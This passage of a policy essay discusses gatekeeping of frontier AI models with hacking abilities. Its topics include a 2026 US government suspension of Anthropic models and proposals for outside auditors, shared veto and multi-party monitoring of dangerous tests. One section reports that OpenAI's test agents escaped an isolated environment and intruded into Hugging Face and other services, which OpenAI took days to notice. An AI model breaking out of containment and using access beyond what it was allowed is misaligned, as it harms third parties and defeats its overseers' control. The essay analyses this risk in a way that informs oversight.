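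Competition gives defenders some protection against being refused access, as it does for people who order DNA. A researcher whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, or download an open-weight model that is some months behind. This protection would disappear if the companies shared a blacklist or a government decided for them. Government control is already a problem at the top level of Anthropic's programme, where an electricity company in another country may need the US government's approval to test its own power grid with the best tools, even though its customers have no say in what that government does.

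The restriction on any particular capability tends to end once open models catch up, which makes it less troubling than a permanent ban. But by then the companies usually have a better model, and the same people decide who may use that one. They can keep this power for as long as their companies stay ahead. People who are always six months behind may be safe from most criminals but still unable to defend themselves against whoever has the newest model.

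### The order of 12 June

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company complied by switching both models off for everyone.

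Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was losing business when it gave this account. The government could reasonably have worried that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one, and it may have had evidence that it did not share.

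Anthropic had argued that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It thought the June order met none of these standards. The order was legally binding, but nobody outside the government could tell what Anthropic had to change, and hundreds of millions of users had no hearing. So a restriction can be legal and still leave people dependent on an official's judgment.

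On 26 June, the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the new safeguards and the earlier ones and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when it suspended the model. A published test before the order, or a quick independent review after it, could have shown whether the suspension was necessary.

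*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised after the standoff to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and to assign teams of employees to make sure the models did not conflict with government priorities. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove mentions the danger that the government could switch off its models whenever it sees fit.

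Government testing can make models safer, and Anthropic may have welcomed it anyway. But a company that has lost its best product in an evening has a reason to please the people responsible. It might, for example, find it harder to refuse the Pentagon next time.

Anthropic made these promises voluntarily, so it can drop them, and a hospital or foreign researcher can't go to court to enforce them. The White House also has a voluntary framework for checking certain closed models for hacking risks, but it did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A statute could cover both kinds of model, require officials to give reasons and set a date on which each restriction expires.

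Some critics want governments to restrict access as little as possible. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that extraordinary interventions need stronger justification, especially when they escape democratic accountability. It notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bombs need enriched uranium, which makes inspection easier. AI has no ingredient as easy to guard. This is a good reason to distrust any plan for permanent control, but a weaker argument against a six-month delay with stated reasons and a right of appeal.

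### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The case for staged access depends on a capability being safer with a few holders than with many. In July 2026 one of those few holders, OpenAI, accidentally caused an intrusion while testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) in an environment it had isolated from the internet. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, found a way out while looking for the solution to a test problem and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took days to notice that they had got into Hugging Face and other services, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

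No criminal had to obtain the models, so a stricter admissions policy would have made no difference. In the formula for the vulnerable world, *p* was the fraction of holders who would attack. Accidents add to it, and they depend on how much each holder uses the capability as well as on what the holder wants. Counting every holder equally therefore misses most of the risk when some use the capability far more than others. For example, if each test of a powerful agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in an escape, a researcher who runs ten tests a year has about a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one that year, while a developer that runs 5,000 has about a 39 per cent chance.

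OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, and it says it has since introduced stronger ones. If it is right about the safeguards, its customers had a safer version than its testers did. That is partly unavoidable, because a developer can't learn how dangerous a model is without letting it try dangerous things. But the most dangerous use of a model may therefore happen before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

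This resembles the nuclear accidents Sagan studied, in which well-meaning organisations made mistakes that their leaders had not ordered. OpenAI decided how well to isolate its tests. Hugging Face bore some of the risk but had no say, much as people who live near a laboratory cannot choose its air filters.

The intrusion weakens the argument that society can relax once only a few respectable companies hold a capability. But one incident can't show how often such escapes happen, and spreading the models more widely would not have prevented this one. Ten thousand developers running the same tests would presumably have had more accidents.

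Hugging Face defended against the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could use without a gatekeeper's permission. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue is right about AI companies like his own, whose engineers could put an open model to work during an attack, but Papadatos is right about a hospital with no security team, which might not know where to begin.

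### Sharing the decisions instead of the models

Giving everyone the newest model would end the gatekeeper's control over access, but it would also remove the delay before dangerous capabilities spread. A less risky way to limit the gatekeeper's power is to leave the model with a few companies and require several parties to agree on decisions about it.

Auditing is the mildest form of outside check on a company that controls access to a dangerous model. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and private organisations helped its own staff test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. Such tests mostly check whether customers could misuse a model. To check the company itself, auditors would also have to inspect its internal experiments and its reasons for refusing access to particular applicants. Auditors who can only report privately to the company have little power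 to change anything, so some decisions also need an outsider who can veto them.

Different decisions call for different rules, and stopping a dangerous test should be easy. Suppose a developer's own monitors have a 60 per cent chance of noticing an escape on the first day. If two outside teams also watch, each with the same independent chance, and any of the three can halt the test, the chance rises to about 94 per cent. False alarms also become more common. If each team needlessly halts 2 per cent of tests, together they will halt almost 6 per cent. This may be acceptable, because a company can repeat a test.

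Taking away a defender's access should be harder, because a hospital that loses its tools during an attack may not be able to wait for a wrong decision to be reversed. Three officials could decide by majority, though, as with the keyholders of the Panopticon, this adds little protection if one person appoints them all. It would help if the company, a public regulator and the defenders' own organisations each appointed one official, and if the excluded defender could see the reasons for the decision and respond to them.

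A law could also let a developer's special controls on a capability lapse once independent testers find an open-weight model that is equally good at it, unless a legislature votes to keep them. By then the controls would inconvenience defenders without depriving attackers of much. Anthropic and OpenAI have both widened access as rivals caught up, but they chose when to do so.

None of these arrangements can control an open-weight model after its release, so any shared decision has to be about whether and when to publish it. At present each developer makes that decision for the whole world. Z.ai briefly held back GLM-5.3 on its own initiative, and a hospital in Manchester or Mumbai had no say in how long. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a minimum delay for models with strong hacking abilities, neither would have to trust the other for long, because anyone could see if a developer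 published early. In the patching example, extending a seven-month buffer by three months would cut the share of the hospital's computers that are unpatched from 25 to about 9 per cent.
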